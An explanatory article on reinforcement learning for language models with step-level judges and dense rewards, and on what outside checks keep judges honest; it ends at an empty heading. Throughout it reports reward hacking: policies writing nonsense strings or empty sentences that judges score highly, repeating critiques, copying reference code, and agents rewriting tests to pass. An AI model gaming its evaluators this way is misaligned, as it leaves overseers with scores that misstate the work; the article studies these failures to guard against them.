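# What anchors step-by-step feedback when no final answer can be checked

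## Step-by-step feedback and why it needs an outside check

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores on its own outputs instead of worked examples. An algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a short program can check the final answer. Advice, research and long office tasks have no final answer that a program can check, so developers increasingly use a second model as a judge to score the steps of an attempt or several qualities of the finished work. But judges make mistakes, and training pushes a model towards outputs that its judge wrongly scores highly, so something other than the judge has to catch those mistakes.

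### How the training works

The model in training is the *policy*. One complete attempt at a task, including any searches or other tool calls, is a *rollout*, and its score is the *reward*. In each round of training, the policy produces rollouts for a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure assigns rewards, and the algorithm makes the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Most recipes also include a *KL penalty*, a term that grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of its starting model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) describes the result as shifting probability among outputs the model could already produce.

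A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts and compares them with one another. The rollout with reward $r_i$ gets the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A positive advantage makes that rollout's tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and the size sets how hard the push is. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A lone success among eight would get +2.65.

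The policy learns only from score differences within a group of answers. A judge that adds two points to every answer has no effect, because the group's mean also rises by two, but adding two points only to the long answers changes what the policy learns.

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). A rule compared the model's mathematical answers with the known ones, test cases checked its code, and a second reward of equal weight covered formatting. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

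The weakness is that every token in a rollout shares one advantage. If a solution tries two wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer, training reinforces those approaches too. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute or more of work yields a single number.

*Dense feedback* may score individual steps, using a model called a *process judge*, or process reward model. *DeepSeekMath* normalizes the step scores across the whole group, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones. A bad fourth step therefore lowers the totals for tokens in steps one through four, but not for those in later steps. This version beat the outcome version on two mathematics benchmarks. Dense feedback may also grade several qualities of a finished output,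 often with a *rubric*, a list of weighted written criteria that a model judge checks one by one.

### Why density matters

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. The standard deviation is zero, and in practice the software sets every advantage to zero. If each rollout passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With pass/fail rewards, a success probability of 0.1 and groups of eight, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the chance that all eight succeed is negligible. About 43% of groups therefore use eight rollouts each and contribute nothing. At a success probability of 0.01 the figure is 92%, so the prompts with the most left to learn are the most likely to be wasted. Groups of 16 would reduce the 43% to about 19%, but would need twice as many rollouts.

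This happens in real training runs. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) reports a run with groups of four and a reward for matching the reference answer exactly, where the policy got its formatting reward and no other signal. Within five steps, a graded reward for word overlap with the same answer gave enough spread to learn from. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that model performance fell as the share of problems with no correct rollout rose (a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model fails more problems anyway.

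Clay and colleagues ran the cleanest test, using a toy task in which models had to produce one particular film quotation. With a pass/fail reward, a model that initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned the task after a flat stretch of 40 steps, while one that started near 0.5% never learned it. They conclude that a reward that is both dense and correct can teach behavior that the starting model almost never shows. They could guarantee that the reward was correct because they knew the target string. In a companion experiment, they built a process judge for a single mathematics problem, giving credit for five known parts of the solution.

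An October 2026 study from the investment company Vanguard shows what happens when a reward's density doesn't match its correctness. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite users' questions into better search queries. They wanted to improve financial search, where only an expert can tell a good query from a poor one. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a four-part rubric for a model judge. Before training, they drew eight rewrites per question from the untrained model and counted how many of these groups of eight got differing scores from each reward.

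| Reward | Groups with a usable signal | Questions with an answer in the top three results after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | n/a | 71.9% |
| Pass/fail on retrieval | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Retrieval score in coarse steps | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Continuous retrieval score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Continuous retrieval score plus rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

The comparison between the last two rows is more informative than the headline comparison of 44% against 6.5%. The continuous retrieval score gave more than six times as many usable groups as the pass/fail reward, but the trained model still did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric produced few more usable groups but improved performance by about two percentage points. Two judges not used in training also rated the resulting answers slightly higher.

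Despite its motive, the study is not evidence about fields without known answers. Its tests used Natural Questions, a public set of general questions with known answers, and the retrieval score was computed by looking for those answers in the retrieved passages. The researchers also redrew groups without spread in the dense runs but kept them in the pass/fail run, so the gap between the two could come from the reward or the redrawing. The groups without spread were probably not the all-failing ones in the 43% calculation, since only 18% of groups failed outright under the pass/fail reward. If that figure and the 6.5% describe the same rollouts, about three quarters of all groups passed unanimously, and the dense reward mostly separated good rewrites from slightly better ones.

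A judge that assigned random numbers would produce spread, and so a "usable" signal, in practically every group. When Clay and colleagues tried random rewards on a broad mix of prompts, the model got worse.

### When the score rises and the work gets worse

In the same interview with Patel, Karpathy gives an extreme example. A team was training a model on math, using another model as the judge, when the reward suddenly jumped to perfect. The solutions started sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that happened to get full marks from the judge. Developers can add that string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy expects the new judge to have other strings like it. His rule of thumb is that a model judge may stay reliable for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

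*DeepSeek-R1* plots another case, in which the reward rose during training against a learned model of helpfulness while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. Codeforces does not measure helpfulness, so the plot shows that another skill got worse, but not whether the answers became less helpful. DeepSeek was concerned enough about the problem to keep learned judges out of its reasoning rewards and to limit preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

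Four terms describe what went wrong. The *proxy score* is the score that training tries to raise, here the helpfulness model's score. A *reference score* is a more trusted score that developers keep out of training and use to check the proxy; papers often call it the gold score. *Over-optimization* is continuing to train after the reference score stops rising with the proxy score. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy score in a way the designers did not intend and would not reward, such as writing "dhdhdhdh". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy reward. Nobody can observe the true objective directly, so a reference score is only a better stand-in for it than the proxy score.

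The query-rewriting study by Bansal and colleagues runs counter to Karpathy's rule of thumb. They trained on a full pass through about 79,000 questions with a frozen model judge in the reward, and retrieval improved. But the judge supplied at most 45% of that reward. The rest came from a check against known answers, which nonsense text could not satisfy.

That check is an example of an *anchor*, a source of information outside the judge that corrects the judge's scores or limits what they can reward. A KL penalty is not an anchor, because it restrains the policy's movement without distinguishing good directions from bad ones.

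### Three tasks, and what to ask of an anchor

Three tasks serve as test cases throughout. In the first, a 40-year-old accountant asks whether to retrain as a nurse. In the second, a user wants a research report of several thousand words, with sources, on whether a town should replace its water pipes. In the third, an agent works for hours to move a company's records from one database to another, making hundreds of tool calls.

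None of them has a final answer to check against. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that in open-ended work generally, several quite different outputs may be valid, and one output may satisfy part of a request and fail the rest. The usual remedy is an approximate judge. According to *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026), this introduces biased evaluation, limits the policy to the judge's own competence, and requires extra computation for every rollout. Whether an anchor can make up for these problems depends on five things.

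An anchor's value depends partly on whether its errors are independent of the judge's. Suppose each wrongly approves one bad report in ten. If their errors are unrelated, one bad report in a hundred gets past both. If both approve the same bad reports because of their confident tone, one in ten still gets through, and the anchor adds nothing. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

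Anchors also differ in whether the policy can influence them. No rollout can change the known answer to a competition problem, but an agent with access to a company's files may be able to change what its work is checked against. Wang and colleagues describe coding agents that pass a test by rewriting it.

Cost limits which outside checks can be applied to every rollout. R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million. At one dollar per human reading, checking them all would have cost about 26 times the $202,000 that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for the computing. An expensive anchor can therefore be used only on a sample, or once in advance, as with the experts who graded 100 rewrites.

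The same run took about 198 hours, but the accountant will not know for years whether nursing was the right choice. By then, the policy that gave the advice will be long out of use.

The last question is how much of quality the anchor covers. Even checking the final answer in mathematics misses a good deal, since models can reach correct answers by faulty reasoning, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. In the water-pipe report, checking that every source exists would not test whether the recommendation follows from those sources. When the judge scores the parts of quality that the anchor doesn't cover, it has no outside check.

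In mathematics and code, the anchor is the final answer, from which developers can also derive labels for individual steps. For other tasks, the anchor could be agreement among several attempts or judges, reference answers and human demonstrations, judges trained on checkable tasks, or stronger model judges, with or without a rubric. Developers could also use the results that tools return while an agent works, real outcomes that arrive later, human raters, users' reactions once a system is in service, or *audits*, in which a more trusted and more expensive judge checks a sample of rollouts.

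## How final answers correct process judges in math and code

Developers of a process judge for mathematics can check its scores against known final answers. They use those answers to label the judge's training data, limit the reward its scores can give, and retrain it as the policy changes. Runs without known answers show how much the judge's training depends on them.

### Labelling steps by where they lead

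The first process judges learned from human feedback. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues trained models on math word problems with feedback on both steps and answers. The next year Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark individual steps as correct or incorrect, producing the widely used PRM800K dataset. Math-Shepherd, also from that year, replaced the annotators with computation. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe both approaches as expensive, since PRM800K required manual annotation and Math-Shepherd requires a great deal of computing.

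To label a step this way, a model reads the problem and the solution up to that step, then finishes the solution several times. The label is the share of these continuations that reach the known answer:

$$v(s_t) = \frac{\text{continuations from step } t \text{ that reach the known answer}}{\text{continuations sampled from step } t}$$

Suppose a pack of three pens costs $2 and the question is what 12 pens cost. A solution begins "12 pens make 4 packs", and seven of eight continuations from there reach the correct answer, $8, so the step gets a label of 0.875. The next step is "4 packs cost 4 × 3 = $12". Only one of eight continuations from there corrects the error and reaches $8, so this step gets 0.125. The drop between the two labels locates the mistake without anyone having to read either step.

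Eight continuations give a rough estimate of the success rate from a step. If the true rate is 75%, the label will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, and halving that error takes 32 continuations. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such methods need about ten times as many rollouts as sampling complete answers alone.

The labels also differ in meaning from an annotator's. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, meaning its expected contribution to the final answer. A false step can get a high value because a strong model recovers from it, and a correct but difficult step can get a low value because a weak model fails after it. If developers counted a step as good whenever any continuation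 succeeded, the 4 × 3 slip would count as good.

### Adding step scores to the outcome reward

Judges trained on either kind of label can help choose among finished answers. Cheng and colleagues trained a judge on PRM800K and used it to pick from 1,024 answers to each problem in MATH, a standard benchmark. Its pick was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer. A judge's mistakes matter more in reinforcement learning, because the policy adapts to them. Developers then also have to decide how to combine the judge's scores with the outcome.

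The simplest choice is a sum, $R = r_{\text{out}} + w \cdot r_{\text{proc}}$, where w sets the weight of the process score. With w = 1, a wrong answer whose steps score 0.9 gets 0.9, and a right answer whose steps score 0.2 gets 1.2. The right answer still gets more, but the policy can gain 0.7 without solving more problems, by writing steps that the judge scores at 0.9 instead of 0.2. The sum could help most in groups where every rollout fails, since only the process scores differ there, but for the same reason the final answers can't correct the judge in those groups. The theory of reward shaping, covered in the next section, identifies added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, but an arbitrary judge's scores may not have that form.

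*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the policy exploited a reward that added points for desirable behaviors to points for a correct answer. At step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. According to the book, changing the reward weights only moves the problem elsewhere, because the policy can still collect behavior points without a right answer.

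The same thing happened in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), where the policy was a judge that wrote critiques. Part of its reward measured how closely those critiques matched human ones. At first the measure was recall, the share of the human points that the policy covered, and the policy learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalizes irrelevant critiques. Late in training, the policy began repeating identical critiques, so the process reward rose and the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the similarity-scoring model to check for repetition, which stopped this exploit but did not prevent a later one.

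### Paying for steps only after a right answer

Multiplying the two rewards instead of adding them removes the payment for wrong answers. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains an agent to answer questions about images by searching, uses

$$R(\tau) = r_{\text{out}}(\tau) \cdot r_{\text{proc}}(\tau)$$

where τ is a rollout and $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its steps look, and the process judge only ranks the right answers. The usual name for this is a correctness gate. *StructReward* (2026) has a version with several parts. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.10, for its format. A right answer in the correct format earns 0.35 even if none of its steps match the reference solution, and up to about 1.21 if they all do.

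*H²R* (2026) compares a gated reward with looser ones on math problems. With the gate, a right answer receives between 0.6 and 1, depending on its process score, and a wrong one receives 0. A soft gate gives wrong answers some reward for their steps.

| Reward | Accuracy | Wrong answers with high process scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| No gate | 39.13% | 34.2% |

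The ordering is as expected, but the accuracy figures exactly match 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46. If the test was that small, the whole effect amounts to a difference of two or three right answers. The last column is better evidence of hacking, although the zero may partly reflect how the researchers counted, since a hard gate gives no step reward to a wrong answer.

When process scores count only if the final answer is correct, every rollout in an all-failing group still gets zero, so hard problems lose the signal that dense feedback was meant to provide. The gate helps on easy problems, where many groups are all correct and the process scores now give their rollouts different rewards.

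In those groups, the judge's scores alone again determine the advantages, and GRPO's normalization magnifies small differences between them. For example, if seven of eight right answers get the top process score and the eighth gets one point less, the *H²R* formula gives them rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives the eighth answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as a lone wrong answer among seven right ones would get. The gate therefore stops the policy from trading correctness for style, but the policy can still learn whatever style the judge scores highest in a correct solution.

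### Retraining the judge during the run

Cui and colleagues kept the sum and focused on correcting the judge. Their method, PRIME, retrains the judge on the policy's newest rollouts, using only their outcomes. Collecting new step labels every round would be far too expensive, so PRIME uses a judge that can learn step scores from whole-answer labels.

The judge is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy. A second copy stays frozen as a reference. The judge's score for the token $y_t$ compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

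$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here x is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $\pi_\phi$ is the judge, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference, and β is a scale factor, 0.05 in these experiments. If the judge assigns a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference assigns it 0.3, the token scores 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. Because logarithms add, the token scores sum to a score for the whole answer. Training raises that total for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, which also changes the token scores.

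Each round of PRIME goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four rollouts for each of 256 prompts, and a program checks the results against known answers or test cases.
2. A filter drops prompts that are too easy or too hard.
3. The judge scores every token, then trains on the checked outcomes.
4. The algorithm computes one advantage from the token scores and another from the outcomes, adds them, and updates the policy.

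After 240 training steps, the PRIME model averaged 41.0% on seven math and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a model trained with outcome rewards only and 28.8% for the starting model. PRIME reached the same training reward as the outcome-only model in 40% as many steps.

The comparison between a frozen judge and an updated one matters more for anchoring. Cui and colleagues trained a judge in advance on 500,000 extra solutions from other models. When they froze it, its accuracy at telling right rollouts from wrong ones started high and fell as the policy changed. The judges they kept updating became more accurate. Surprisingly, a judge that started as a plain copy of the policy's starting model also led to better training than the judge trained on the extra solutions. They guess this is because it learned only from the kind of text it had to score.

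The design builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which found that adding step-level data did not improve such a judge. This suggests that a large supply of checked outcomes can replace much of the step-level annotation. However, the result is for choosing among finished math solutions, so step labels may still be useful in training.

PRIME needs a checked result for every rollout it learns from. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes it as applicable only to tasks with binary outcomes. This seems slightly too strict, because Cui and colleagues scored code by the fraction of tests passed. PRIME still can't help with the accountant's question about nursing, which produces no outcome during training.

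### Doing without a separate judge

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process judges among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned judge leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the whole system. DeepSeek found process judges useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computing. The paper adds that this failure does not prove the approach cannot work.

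PRIME addresses each of these objections. It scores tokens, so nobody has to define a step, and it takes its labels from outcomes and retrains the judge in every round. But Cui and colleagues tested it on a model with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek's, so their results do not settle whether it would be worthwhile at DeepSeek's scale. Like DeepSeek, Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that process judges often beat outcome judges at selecting answers but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning. Even the benefit for selection may shrink as models improve. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that for two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, selecting answers with outside process judges was no better than taking the most common answer.

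Outcome training may also provide more step-level feedback than it appears to. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) note that rollouts in a group often begin with the same words. If some of these rollouts succeed and others fail, their gradients on the shared opening partly cancel. The net gradient is the same as if a process judge had scored the opening by the average outcome of the rollouts that contain it. That average is a continuation label, as in Math-Shepherd, but it comes from rollouts GRPO has already sampled. The proof assumes one update per batch and a common GRPO variant that weights all tokens equally.

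Sullivan and Koller give an example with six rollouts. Three share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, and the other three earn 0.5 each. The group averages 0.42 and the rollouts with the shared opening average 0.33, so the opening gets a normalized advantage of −0.22. Training therefore makes the opening less likely, even though the best rollout starts with it, and applies this penalty three times, once for each rollout that contains it. Sullivan and Koller correct this by dividing each token's contribution to the update by the number of rollouts that share it. Their version beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on small models.

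They report that 99.8% of groups of six had some shared structure in a real training run, though a group counts as soon as two rollouts open with the same few words. Their more useful finding is that the shared portion of the rollouts grew as training went on. After two rollouts diverge, however, every later token still gets the advantage of its whole rollout, so the problem of crediting individual steps remains for most of a varied solution. This hidden judge is appealing because its scores are averages of checked outcomes, which leaves no separate judgments to exploit.

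### Training without known answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process judge's score as the reward. They ran this with two publicly available judges and used the known answers only to track accuracy.

With a judge from the Skywork series, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never passed 3–4%. With a Qwen judge, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero. This roughly matches Karpathy's rule of thumb that a model judge fails within 100 steps.

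The policies exploited the judges in different ways. The Skywork judge estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the policy trained against it learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. To see how much of the gain in score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after, and rephrasing cut it to 0.472. That drop of 0.169 is 43% of the gain. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but it can hardly have come from correct reasoning either, because accuracy was near zero.

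The Qwen judge looked for wrong steps, and the reward was the score of the worst step. The policy learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence received the maximum score because it contained no error.

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 3–4% is a single problem. A model this small could solve almost none of them before training, so training had little good work to reinforce. The runs show that these judges' scores can approach their maximum without any mathematical progress, but not that training on those scores would ruin a policy that could already solve many of the problems.

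Cheng, Li and colleagues had better results with a stronger policy. In a post about the project, they reported that their 7-billion-parameter math model averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks when its only rewards came from a judge they had trained on PRM800K, compared with 48.3% when it was trained on known answers alone. However, the 49.3% figure comes from before reward hacking set in, so someone had to notice the hacking and go back to an earlier version. The judge also relied on outside information, because it had learned from human labels on mathematical steps.

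The result also depended on how they combined the step scores. The usual method, as in *DeepSeekMath*, adds up the scores of all later steps. With that method, training collapsed almost at once because the policy learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. Cheng and colleagues used the lowest score instead. For steps scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is 2.8 and the minimum is 0.2. Adding a harmless step that scores 0.9 raises the sum to 3.7 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. Using the minimum removes the incentive to add such steps, but as the Qwen run shows, it can reward a policy for attempting nothing.

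A small number of known answers made training much more stable. *Logs of PURE*, the training records for the project, give results for the judge combined with different numbers of them:

| Training problems | Problems with a known answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 50.9% |
| 8,000 | 800 | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | 80 | 48.3% |
| 80,000 | 8,000 | 49.4% |

With answers to 800 of the 8,000 problems, the model trained stably for 500 steps. With all 8,000 answers, even the summed scores became usable and gave 51.2% accuracy. The accuracy differences are weak evidence, because nearly all the gap between 800 and 80 answers comes from about nine problems on AIME and AMC, two small competition tests. The stability results are encouraging for tasks where developers can check only a fraction of the work, but the checks in this experiment were exact, and the 90% of problems without answers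 were of the same kind as the rest.

### What a right answer can miss

A final answer cannot correct a process judge when the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that answer hard science questions correctly by guessing a candidate and checking whether it fits, instead of deriving it. It conjectures that outcome rewards encourage guessing, since guessing is better than giving up and a correct guess gets the same reward as a derivation, but it does not test this with a training experiment. It proposes penalizing the process as well as the outcome. That requires a process judge, and in these cases the final answer cannot be used to detect a bad step the judge missed.

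A policy can pass weak code tests without doing the work. In *Kevin* (2025), researchers trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors, with an existing implementation as the reference. Smaller models often copied the reference or called it from their own code. GRPO-style normalization made this worse, because when every attempt that didn't rely on the reference failed, a copied one was the only success in its group and got a very large advantage. A stronger starting model cheated less but still rewrote only the easy operations and used the reference for the important ones. The researchers then gave zero reward to any program that used the reference library's functions. Sampled audits, discussed later, can uncover such weaknesses.

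Even the programs that compare mathematical answers make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues found that their checker had accepted some long, highly repetitive outputs as correct. Training on these outputs collapsed the policy within five updates.

Formal proof checkers close most of these gaps. When a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a small trusted program can confirm that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. The program rejects a guess with no derivation and a proof with even one bad step, regardless of style. A task that can be stated in such a language therefore doesn't need a learned judge to decide whether the work is correct. A judge might still help predict which valid steps are useful, but its mistakes would waste time without letting a false proof pass. Proofs in ordinary language still need a human or model grader.

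The translation can still be wrong, and a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless. For the database migration, a company could have a program check that every old record appears exactly once in the new system with the same values. The company would find it harder to specify which of two conflicting customer addresses to keep. A program could also verify some of the arithmetic in the water-pipe report, but the report's recommendation also depends on uncertain forecasts and on what the town values. Even less of the accountant's question could be formalized.

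## What theory says about feedback without a final answer

No proof checker or answer key can settle the accountant's question, but theorists have worked out some of what step-by-step feedback can and cannot do in such cases. They developed most of these results with games, robots or mathematics in mind, so the assumptions may not hold for open-ended tasks.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

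In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for making progress. The agent learned to ride in a loop because every lap earned more reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

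$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Whichever Φ the developer picks, the policy that was best under the original reward remains best after the addition. With γ = 1, a loop that returns to its starting state earns exactly zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward is safe in general. Unless the developer knows more about the environment, any other addition may make a worse policy come out on top.

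For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and Φ could be a process judge's running estimate of how good the result will be. Suppose a judge rates the water-pipe report 0.4 before any text exists, then 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 after its three sections. With γ = 1, the sections receive rewards of +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. A fourth section that leaves the rating at 0.8 adds no reward, so the policy can't increase its reward by padding the way it did when Cheng and colleagues added up raw step scores.

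This safety also means that the potential can only affect how learning proceeds. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves this for a family of algorithms that learn a value for each action. A learner given the extra rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potential added to its initial values. The potential therefore speeds up or slows down learning, depending on how good it is.

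### Setting the outcome reward to zero

Now add up the extra rewards over a whole rollout with γ = 1. Every rating in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

For the report, the step scores add up to 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, which is the closing rating of 0.8 minus the opening rating of 0.4. The opening rating is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so GRPO's comparison within the group removes it. In mathematics, the objective also includes a checked outcome. For the accountant's question, the outcome reward is zero, so the judge's closing rating is the whole objective. Scoring the steps may help the policy reach a high closing rating sooner, but it does not make that rating more accurate.

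In tasks that end, the guarantee also requires Φ to have the same value at every ending, normally zero. Suppose one database migration passes 70% of the final checks and gets a closing rating of 0.2 from the judge, while another passes 50% and gets 0.9. If the closing ratings count, the totals are 0.9 and 1.4 (leaving out the shared opening rating), and the worse migration scores higher. If Φ is fixed at zero at the end, the totals are 0.7 and 0.5, and the better migration scores higher. But if Φ is zero at the end and there are no final checks, every rollout of the prompt gets the same total, −Φ(s₀), so there is nothing to optimize.

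Shaping preserves the objective set by an existing outcome reward, but it cannot replace a missing reward. So a developer with no outcome to check must either train towards the judge's final opinion or have no objective.

In text, the protection depends almost entirely on the condition on endings. A growing document never returns to an earlier state, as a bicycle can, so any step scores can be written as potential differences by setting Φ to the running total of the scores so far. Writing a judge's scores in this form therefore gives no protection unless the totals are also equal across endings.

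*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to enforce this for process judges. The simpler method subtracts a rollout's average step score from each of its step scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.7, so they become +0.2, +0.2, −0.5 and +0.1, which sum to zero. The rollout's total then equals its outcome reward, and the judge's scores only affect how credit is spread among the steps. The second method caps the totals of wrong answers just below the total of the best right answer and raises the totals of other right answers to match the best one.

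Forbes and colleagues tried both corrections on an existing dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with every line of reasoning labelled +1 or −1. When they added the line labels to the outcome reward, 7.4% of all solutions were right and had the top total for their question, and another 3.2% had the top total but were wrong. About three in ten of the top-scoring solutions were therefore wrong, although some of these may belong to questions for which the dataset has no right solution. Both corrections brought the 3.2% down to zero, because by construction they give right answers higher totals than wrong ones. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model, so it remains open whether the redistributed scores speed up learning. For the accountant's question, the simpler correction would give every rollout a total of zero.

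### Recovering step scores from outcomes

Some of what step labels provide is recoverable from outcomes alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed collection of rollouts from one policy, each with a single true total score. A developer looks for a function that gives each step a reward, such that the step rewards in each rollout add up to its known total as closely as possible. The developer can then train on these step rewards as if someone had labelled the steps. For any new policy, the error in its estimated value is at most on the order of

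$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored rollouts, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the old policy did. Training on true step labels depends on the same C, so outcome labels are no harder to learn from, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

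This was surprising because totals seem to require much stricter coverage, over whole rollouts. Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain choice at each of 20 steps. The rollout that contains all 20 choices is then 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as before. If many routes lead through the same states, as on a game board, C might still be only 2. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to C, so a value of a million instead of 2 would require vastly more data.

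This benefit mostly disappears for language models. Jia and colleagues point out that when the state is all the text so far, the last state contains the whole rollout, so the small C becomes as large as the huge one. Outcome labels are still no worse than step labels, but the guarantee is weak for both. The migration agent may be a partial exception, because different sequences of tool calls can leave the database in the same condition. That would help only if the reward and the agent's next decision both depended on the database's condition and not on the calls that produced it.

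The theorem also requires that the candidates include the true reward function and that the data is collected in advance, whereas GRPO-style reinforcement learning generates new rollouts during training. For open-ended work, the hardest assumption to meet is that each total is correct. If the totals come from a model judge, the method recovers step scores that add up to the judge's totals, which may be wrong. A town using this method on water-pipe reports would still need sound overall verdicts on a few thousand of them, but it might not need anyone to label the paragraphs.

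In the same paper, Jia and colleagues also analyzed labels like Math-Shepherd's, which measure how often continuations from a step succeed. They proved that rewarding the *change* in expected success at each step leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome, whichever policy writes the continuations. Rewarding the *level* of expected success instead can lead to a worse policy, and in a case they constructed, it loses at least a third of the full reward range.

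Suppose a solution's chance of success starts at 50%, then rises to 75% after the first step and 100% after the second. The levels after the two steps sum to 1.75, and the changes sum to 0.5. Padding the solution with two restatements of the problem at the 75% stage would raise the sum of the levels to 3.25 but leave the sum of the changes at 0.5. In text, these changes are again potential differences, except that the final potential is the checked outcome. Without that check, the final potential has to come from a judge.

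### Whether any proxy is safe to maximize

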